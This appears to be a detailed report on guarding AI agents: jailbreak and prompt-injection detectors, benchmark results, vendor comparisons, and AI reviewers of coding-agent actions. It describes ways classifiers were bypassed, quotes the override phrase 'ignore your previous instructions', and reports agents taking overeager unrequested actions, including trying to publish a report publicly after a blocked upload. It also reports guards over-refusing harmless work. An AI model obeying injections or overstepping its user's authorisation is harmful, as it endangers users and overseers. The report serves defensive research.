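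The probe detected stored jailbreak attempts almost as well as a classifier built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which suppliers don't normally give to customers who rent a model. The sales company would need its supplier to build one and probably to retrain it for each new model.

### Training a guard from a written policy

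A company that wants to train a classifier may have a policy but few examples of people breaking it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generated examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. The list permitted explaining school chemistry, for example, but prohibited explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

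A language model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests then wrote questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples and disguised them with known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model generate new attacks, and added ordinary harmless conversations to reduce false alarms. They trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier scored the answer after every token, so the software could stop a harmful answer partway through.

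The sales company could apply the same method to a rule that the assistant may send customers details of their own orders but not of anyone else's. A model would write thousands of emails, some that follow the rule and some that break it. The harmless emails matter as much as the violations, because without them the guard might learn to flag every email that mentions an order.

Sharma and colleagues' prototype guard refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to use. For a later version, they added many more permitted categories, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. They chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5% on one set of chatbot conversations. The later version refused an extra 0.38% of Claude.ai conversations and added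 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The false-positive rate also depended on the scope of the policy. The 0.38% figure is for a guard that covered only chemical weapons. The improved method's rate was about 1.74% with the prototype's broader policy, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A guard trained on generated attacks may miss kinds of attack that the generator didn't produce. Cunningham and colleagues later got past the 2025 design by splitting a harmful question across several functions in a program and telling the model to reassemble it. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk, proposes addressing such failures with a continuing cycle in which AI agents attack the live guard, and the guard is then retrained on both the attacks it misses and the harmless prompts it wrongly blocks.

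### How the 2026 version cut the cost

The current system combines a probe with a classifier. The probe checks every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which examines the request and answer together. The final raw score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. Because a flag from the probe triggers a second check rather than a refusal, the probe can have a high false-positive rate without annoying users.

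The cost of such a system is

cost per exchange = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check

An intermediate version used a small language model for the first check. It used a third as much compute as the second model and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to check everything with the second model. A probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the intermediate version's total. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving.

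The table compares the tested versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Version | Cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output checks | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
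| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute used by the older guard, not of the compute used to run Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the guard adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. Part of the fall is due to Opus 4 needing more compute than 3.5 Sonnet, which makes the guard's percentage smaller.

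The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which would make the fall about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The final version's rate also comes from a trial in which the software recorded flags without acting on them.

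The security gain over the intermediate versions is also uncertain, because testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Assuming such discoveries occur independently at a constant rate, testers would still have found one or none about 48% of the time if the final version were no better than the one before it. The evidence for the fall in cost is much stronger. All of these figures concern users who try to extract weapons information, so they don't show how well the same design would catch instructions planted in a customer's email.

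### What happens after a flag?

The same flag can lead to very different outcomes for the sales assistant, depending on how the company sets up the response.

| Response | Effect on a real attack | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the text | The agent never receives the instruction | A real customer may get no reply |
| Warn the agent | The agent may still follow the instruction | A little extra text to process |
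| Refuse the action | The action fails, but the agent may try another | Often one retry |
| Ask a human | The result depends on the person's judgement | Staff time and a delay |
| Stop the run | The agent can do nothing further | The rest of the task stays unfinished |

At the 1% false-positive rate used earlier, the detector wrongly flags about 100 of the assistant's 10,000 weekly tool outputs. If the software drops flagged text, the assistant loses those harmless outputs. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take more than eight hours a week. If the software stops the whole run after a flag and each run involves 20 outputs, false alarms will stop about 18% of runs, or 91 of the 500 each week, assuming the errors are independent.

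Meta's tests of AlignmentCheck treated a flag as the end of the run, so a single false alarm could fail a task that the agent would otherwise have completed. On harmless tasks from AgentDojo, this cut the success rate by about a tenth, from 47.7% to 43.1%. LlamaFirewall's response to insecure code is less disruptive. CodeShield, a scanner that uses fixed rules, rejects the code and lets the coding agent revise it until it passes.

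The cost of a false alarm should also influence the threshold. If *p* is the probability that a text is hostile, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the expected loss from letting an attack through, a response that reliably stops the attack is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

In the earlier example, the agent followed 2% of the injections it received, a third of those got past the limit on addresses, and a leak cost £400,000. This makes *L* about £2,700. If a human check costs £5 and the person always judges correctly, the check is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 0.2%. If stopping a run costs £500, stopping is worthwhile only when the probability is above about 16%. A company could therefore send moderately suspicious emails to a person and stop the run only for the most suspicious ones. It would first have to work out what probability of an attack each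 detector score corresponds to, since a score of 0.16 does not necessarily mean a 16% chance.

Another response, which Anthropic uses for some of its models, is to switch to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which can give less help to someone with harmful aims. A false alarm then produces a weaker answer instead of a refusal, but this can still seriously hinder specialists. Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 for routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent switches, and does not recommend the model for professional biology research.

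Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger is the model's expertise. It works less well against the hostile email, because the weaker model would receive the same planted instruction and might be more likely to follow it. The user may also not understand what caused the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that the checks cover files, search results and connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

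A company's software has to carry out the chosen response in time. During tests of the 2025 classifiers, one report appeared to show an attack that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced the apparent success to a software error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

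## How many attacks do detectors catch, and at what cost in false alarms?

A company deciding how to respond to a flag needs to know how often its detector is right. In tests on stored attacks, the best downloadable detectors now catch most injections in simulated tool outputs and rarely flag harmless outputs. Others have excellent scores on a public benchmark but catch almost no injections in tool outputs, or flag so many harmless outputs that an agent could hardly finish a task.

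The most detailed evidence comes from Liu's October 2026 tests, which covered fifteen detectors and two judges. The detectors range from classifiers released in 2023 to models built for AI agents in 2026.

### Labelling outputs without a model

Such a test needs tool outputs known to be harmless and others known to contain an injection. A live agent may call different tools on every run, so somebody would have to label its outputs by hand.

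Liu therefore ran the tasks without the agent's model. AgentDojo includes an answer key that lists the tool calls needed to complete each task. Ordinary software made those calls in a clean copy of the environment and recorded what the tools returned. In one banking task, it updated the user's password and then paid a bill. The 97 tasks produced 339 outputs, none of which could contain an attack because nobody had planted one.

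Liu then planted an attack in every place the benchmark provides for one, such as the description of a calendar event, and made the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version, since the difference had to come from planted text, and as harmless if it stayed the same. Liu had first searched for the attacker's exact words, but AgentDojo breaks up long lines when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output carrying one of the attacks as harmless.

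The same method worked on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu planted the attacks there in product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. The third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions with attacks inserted into them.

### High scores that don't carry over

The table gives Liu's results for seven of the fifteen detectors and both judges. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last three use a threshold set separately for each benchmark so that the detector flags 1% of that benchmark's harmless texts.

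| Detector or judge | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
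| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard has by far the best score on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flags many harmless outputs. In the banking task, it gave the confirmation "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the highest possible. Many harmless outputs score as high as the injected ones, so a threshold that passes 99% of the harmless outputs also passes nearly all the attacks.

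The false alarms alone would make PIGuard unusable for many agents. An AgentDojo task involves three or four tool outputs on average, and Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of them. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, which stopped 59.8% of the tasks that contained no attack.

Larger models did not catch more attacks. Horizon-Labs, with 308 million parameters, caught more on both agent benchmarks than the judges, which have 7 or 8 billion. Sheltron, with 68 million, caught 95.2% of the injections on τ-bench.

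To measure how well one benchmark predicts another, Liu used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of detectors and checks whether the one that did better on the first benchmark also did better on the second:

correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Of the 105 possible pairs among the fifteen detectors, 53 had the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo and 52 had the opposite order, which gives a correlation of 0.01. A company that chose between two of these detectors by BIPIA score would pick the one that ranks higher on AgentDojo only about half the time. Leaving out PIGuard raises the correlation only to about 0.12, so PIGuard is not the only reason it is low.

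Detector rankings differed considerably even between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Sixty-seven pairs of detectors had the same order on both and 38 had opposite orders, for a correlation of 0.28. With only 15 detectors, neither correlation differs significantly from zero. The true correlation between the two agent benchmarks could be moderately strong, but a company still couldn't rely on results from one to choose a detector for the other.

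False-positive rates correlated much more strongly between the agent benchmarks, at 0.67, but a low rate on ordinary prose did not mean a low rate on those benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench. The sales company could measure each candidate detector's false-positive rate before buying by running it on a few thousand recorded normal tool outputs from its own assistant.

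Formatting explains some of the false alarms. Many tools label each value in the records they return, such as by putting "message:" before the text of a confirmation. When Liu removed these labels from one set of outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate barely changed. Sheltron accepts a tag for the source of a text, and using the specific tag for tool results instead of a general one cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. But PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

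### How solid is the 1% threshold?

Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test. This favours the detectors, because a company has to choose its threshold before it sees the texts it will screen.

The AgentDojo threshold also depends on little data. Liu's totals imply that, of the 339 outputs in each replay, 144 changed when Liu planted an attack and 195 did not. The 585 harmless outputs in the test are therefore the same 195 counted three times, once for each type of attack. One or two unusual outputs can determine where the 1% threshold falls. For the Llama judge, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 26.6% to 75.2%.

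The test's harmless examples also leave out the clean versions of the 144 outputs that changed, which are the ones where an outsider's text can appear. These seem harder to classify, since Liu's figures imply that PIGuard at its default threshold wrongly flagged about 42% of them, compared with 20% of the other 195. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms in the AgentDojo test could therefore give a higher rate in real use, at least for some detectors. The τ-bench results do not have this problem, because Liu compared the injected outputs there with all 1,533 clean ones.

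Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy records, and real web pages and documents are messier. Liu expects the exact rates to change in deployment but thinks the pattern on both benchmarks will last, with detectors built for agents performing best and the same detectors raising too many alarms. All the detection rates are upper bounds because attackers can adapt.

### Training data explains much of the pattern

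Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, including whole emails, tables and programming answers. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu's main results use only the test half, none of which appeared in PIGuard's training data. But the same generator produced both halves, and the attacks appear in the same kinds of document. PIGuard's score of 95.1% therefore measures how well it detects attacks similar to those it was trained on.

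PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, which helps to separate the effect of an attack's wording from that of the surrounding text. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks when they appeared inside product records, compared with 55.8% of the outputs carrying one of the nine attacks that its training data lacked. Nine attacks are too few to interpret such a small difference, but a large benefit from training on the wording should have been visible.

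Horizon-Labs was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. It had the best results on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu searched the five relevant datasets and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks. Prismor, which was trained on prompts, catches AgentDojo's attacks, which address the model directly with phrases like "ignore your previous instructions", but misses most of the attacks in τ-bench's product names.

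Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that look like its training inputs. The results fit this explanation well but don't prove it. Only two detectors had public training data to check, and the searches found only exact copies. A stronger test would be to train the same network twice, once on short prompts and once on tool outputs, and compare the two.

For *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin combined 18 datasets, trained classifiers on all but one, and tested them on the one left out. Liu reports that scores were lower than when training and test examples came from the same datasets. This may be partly because eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can label those correctly by recognising the dataset, without learning anything about attacks.

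Public comparisons can allow the same shortcut. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* concluded that PIGuard was effective against BIPIA's email and table attacks. The attacks were inside emails and tables, while the harmless examples were prompts from another dataset, so a detector could do well just by telling documents from prompts.

The comparison used the F1 score, which combines the detection rate (often called recall) with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

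F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the table test, a detector from the company Deepset caught every attack and had an F1 score of 0.87. Liu excluded a Deepset detector as unusable because it flagged every passage from software documentation and more than three quarters of the harmless tool outputs. Such a flaw could go unnoticed in the table test because two thirds of its examples were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 0.80. Mozilla.ai's figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, which is consistent with the false alarms that Liu later measured.

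### What the judges and detectors miss

The two judges received the user's request with each tool output and decided whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. They caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks. This is respectable for models with no special training for the task, but the best detectors did better at a much lower cost. A model that judges well also isn't necessarily a safe agent, because it can recognise an injection and still obey it.

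The wording of a judge's prompt can affect which attacks it catches. Some BIPIA attacks try to change how the assistant answers the user, for example by making it reverse the text. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of these, probably because its prompt was about actions and tasks. It caught 69% of one kind of attack involving code and 61% of another. Liu tried only one prompt, and a different one might have produced a different pattern.

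Sheltron, a small detector, performed worse when it was also given the user's request, which it can accept as input although its documentation doesn't describe this use. Its detection rate on AgentDojo at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and its false-positive rate on τ-bench at its default setting rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

Almost every detector and judge that Liu examined missed most injections that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. On BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%. These misses may do the sales company little harm, since an assistant that writes a poem while answering customers only wastes some time.

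### One real alarm in thirteen

Horizon-Labs catches more attacks than Prompt Guard 2, but most of its alarms would still be false. Its detection rate is 82.2%, so it would catch about eight of the ten injections among the sales assistant's 10,000 weekly tool outputs. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 100 harmless outputs, so about one in 13 flagged outputs would contain an injection.

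The general formula is

share of flags that are real = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of outputs that contain an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. For this example, it gives 0.000822 / (0.000822 + 0.00999), or 7.6%.

Even catching every injection would only raise this to about one in 11. Reducing false alarms helps far more, as the table shows for a detector that catches 82.2% of injections.

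| Share of outputs with an injection | Real flags at 1% false positives | Real flags at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 8% |

The share of injections in real mailboxes probably varies widely, and a company under attack could have many more than one in 1,000. An assistant that reads only internal documents might go months without encountering an injection, so almost every flag in that time would be a false alarm.

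If one output in 1,000 is injected, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.08% for half of its flags to be real. None of the tests on tool outputs is large enough to confirm a rate that low. As a rule of thumb, if a detector flags none of *n* independent harmless texts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3/*n*. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs, so its true rate could be almost 0.9%. Confirming 0.08% would take nearly 4,000 harmless outputs without a flag. On τ-bench, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the clean outputs at its default threshold, which would mean about 70 false alarms a week for the sales assistant.

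A second check can remove many of these alarms, as in Anthropic's design for weapons questions. If the second check cleared 90 of the assistant's 100 false alarms and kept all eight real ones, eight of the 18 remaining flags would be real. The gain would be smaller if both checks tended to err on the same emails.

### When vendors run the comparison

Liu did not test any commercial service, and most published comparisons of commercial guardrails come from companies that sell one. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DKnownAI Guard, their own company's product, with services from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard had the highest detection rate, 96.5%, and the highest true-negative rate (the share of harmless texts that a guardrail passes), 90.4%. Its false-positive rate was therefore 9.6%.

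DKnownAI Guard narrowly led its competitors on both measures. It caught 822 of the 852 harmful texts, ten more than Lakera Guard, and let through 150 of the 166 harmless texts, one more than Amazon's product.

The choice of texts is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues drew all 1,018 from datasets of attacks and harmful requests, then had people relabel 166 of them as harmless. They do not say who relabelled them or whether those people already knew how the products had responded. The researchers acknowledge that borderline cases like these should cause more false alarms than normal business text. The harmful texts include hate speech and pornography as well as injections, so the 96.5% detection rate covers more than injections. The study also applied different thresholds to the products. It counted a text as blocked by Microsoft's product if the product found harmful content of any severity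 above zero, but as blocked by Lakera's only if the result had high confidence.

*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), a study for the consultancy ML6, tested four commercial products on about 80,000 Dutch prompts. ML6 doesn't appear to sell a competing guardrail, but Sendín's biography mentions collaboration with Cisco, whose product had the best F1 score. The table compares the two sets of results.

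| Product | Caught, Li and colleagues | Wrongly flagged, Li and colleagues | Caught, Sendín | Wrongly flagged, Sendín |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 10.2% | 32.7% | 6.9% |
| Microsoft Azure | 83.9% | 14.5% | 63.8% | 10.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 12.7% | – | – |
| DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% | 9.6% | – | – |
| Cisco AI Defense | – | – | 84.3% | 8.9% |
| Google Model Armor | – | – | 84.6% | 15.5% |

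Amazon's product caught slightly more attacks than Microsoft's in one comparison and about half as many in the other. The language, the kinds of attack and the settings all differed between the two, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal. A company that read only one comparison could easily choose the wrong product for its use.

Sendín's results also show that alarms look more reliable in a test with many attacks. Of the prompts that Cisco's product flagged, 84.7% were harmful, but so were 37% of all prompts in the test. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts would be harmful. The test included ambiguous prompts and frustrated users, so the false-positive rate on routine requests may be lower.

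Other developers have also done well in their own tests. DeepKeep (2026) reported an F1 score of nearly 0.98 for its guardrail on attacks in several languages, ahead of free models from Meta and Nvidia. The same is true of academic researchers. *WARD* (2026) tested guards on agents doing 802 tasks on simulated websites. With an agent based on GPT-4o, the paper's own two guards flagged about 0.25% of harmless steps, while two versions of a competing guard flagged 7.2% and 13.1% and reduced the agent's performance by 5.9% and 7.9%.

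This can happen without bad faith, because developers build a guard for the attacks they have in mind and then tend to test it on similar ones. That gives it the same advantage that PIGuard had on BIPIA. Some vendors do publish less flattering conclusions. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared several products, including one from their employer, Enkrypt AI, and found that stronger security often made a system less usable.

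### Independent tests of commercial products

Independent tests are only starting to appear. SecureIQLab, a Texas laboratory, tested twelve commercial web application firewalls and included prompt injection for the first time. Nine scored 100% on prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%. On 1,452 harmless web requests, four products raised no false alarms, and the worst flagged 18.9%.

A buyer can't combine these two sets of figures, because the false-alarm figures come from ordinary web traffic. The laboratory used only 35 harmless cases for language models and scored them separately. Even a product that passed all 35 could still wrongly flag about 8% of harmless inputs, far too many for the sales assistant. A web firewall also mainly screens requests sent to an application, so a perfect score is little evidence that it would catch a hostile email that an agent fetches through its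 mail tool.

A more relevant test has been under way since April. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes a plan to test up to 20 products built to protect language models. The test includes indirect injection and eight kinds of harmless traffic that could cause false alarms, such as business identifiers, text in several languages and quotations of malicious text. The laboratory, which has a commercial interest in independent testing, argues that vendors' claims had until then rested on their own tests. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a listing by a security-testing standards association, gave 20 July as the publication date, but the results did not appear to be public by early October.

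NSS Labs, another testing company, has proposed its own framework for testing guardrails. According to IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026), it had support from F5, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, all of which sell products that such tests would cover.

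## Does an AI reviewer stop more dangerous actions than a human one?

Detectors check what an agent reads, but a company also needs to check what the agent does. For coding agents, a person has usually done this by approving each risky command. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second AI model make most of these decisions. In the largest direct comparison, which Anthropic ran, people stopped 14% of dangerous commands and the AI reviewer stopped 89%. In an independent test with ambiguous requests, the same reviewer stopped only 19% of dangerous actions.

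Anthropic's reviewer is part of auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic described the design in March 2026 and made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it later became the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, while scripted runs still start with manual approval.

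### Three tiers and a two-stage judge

Auto mode sorts each tool call into one of three tiers. The first covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, plus any commands the user has chosen to always allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which the user can review afterwards through version control. Auto mode allows calls in these two tiers without checking them first. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a judge.

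An "always allow" rule could let a dangerous command skip the judge. For example, a user who allows every Python command has in effect allowed anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Auto mode has a list of rules this broad and suspends them, but Anthropic acknowledges that the list is incomplete.

The judge works in two stages. First, it gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, it reexamines the action and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slow second stage rarely runs.

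The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool outputs or the agent's explanations, so neither a hostile web page nor those explanations can influence it directly. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool outputs made the judge worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

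Hiding the tool outputs deprives the judge of useful evidence. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the judge can't check whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. By August, Anthropic was giving the judge some extra facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

The judge's policy has more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion, disabling logs and skipping review on shared systems. The user must have authorised the action itself, so "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. This is stricter than Meta's AlignmentCheck, which is prompted to allow any action related to the user's goal.

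When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode hands control back to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

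An agent can also delegate part of its work to a second agent. The second agent treats its instructions as a user's request, so an unauthorised task would look authorised within its session. The judge therefore checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

### The March results

Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

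| Stages used | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40, but it also makes the judge miss 57 of the leaks instead of 18, and more than twice as many of the overeager actions.

The 17% figure is about nine missed actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which could well be the hardest for a judge to catch too.

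In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of each rewrite outweighed its benefits.

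The value of auto mode depends on how carefully people check actions without it. Anthropic described it as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off approvals, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

### How people use approval prompts

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to its August figures. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate is weak evidence of this on its own, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's AI reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Claude Code users' rejection of 39% of the plans the agent proposes is stronger evidence, although people may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

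Many users have also switched off some or all of the checks. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command that begins with "python". For these people, an AI reviewer replaces very little human review.

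### One planted command and 1,053 testers

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would block the same commands.

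| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In Anthropic's data, testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Auto mode caught 800 commands that testers missed, while testers caught 6 that auto mode missed, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If either reviewer could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding a typical tester to auto mode would have made almost no difference.

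The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between the testers and auto mode, since even fresh testers missed about 83%.

The test setting may have caused some of those misses. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and they may reasonably have assumed that a research company wouldn't let them destroy anything. An engineer working on a live customer database has much more reason to read the prompt. But being watched could have made the testers more careful, so it isn't certain whether the setting raised or lowered the number of misses overall.

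Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether everyone catches one in seven or a few careful people catch nearly all they see. If it's the latter, a company could give the careful people the job of reviewing. The study also can't show whether people would improve after a warning or a near miss. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% would depend heavily on how auto mode handles those few.

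The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like sensible problem-solving. This may be why auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands but 17% of the real overeager actions in March. Anthropic reports no false-positive rate from the study for either reviewer, and a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every planted command. Auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate in March suggests that it wasn't refusing everything, but that rate comes from different actions.

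The study is good evidence that people who routinely click through prompts catch few dangerous commands. It is much weaker evidence about an experienced engineer who reviews five important changes a day to a system they know well.

### Flagged sessions from real use

The earlier comparison drew on real use rather than an artificial setting. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode, and the rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic examined.

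Users chose their own mode, and their choices probably made auto mode look better. Anthropic had advised them in March to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure by hand. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a payroll and business software company, who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake can cause serious harm, however careful the reviewers are.

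Counting only flagged sessions can also distort the result. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flags all the harmful ones. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the amount of harm is the same. This could happen if longer autonomous runs give the pipeline more to flag. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode.

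The model that graded the sessions also had to assess how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action. Auto mode's judge is weakest at this kind of question. If the grader and the judge both misread a vague request as consent, the judge would let the action through and the grader would leave it out of the count of unrequested harm.

### Auto-review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review, but it examines far fewer actions. Codex normally runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these limits stay the same, and the AI reviewer only replaces the person who decides on requests to go beyond them. The reviewer can approve low-risk requests, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

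*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so the reviewer removed more than 99% of interruptions.

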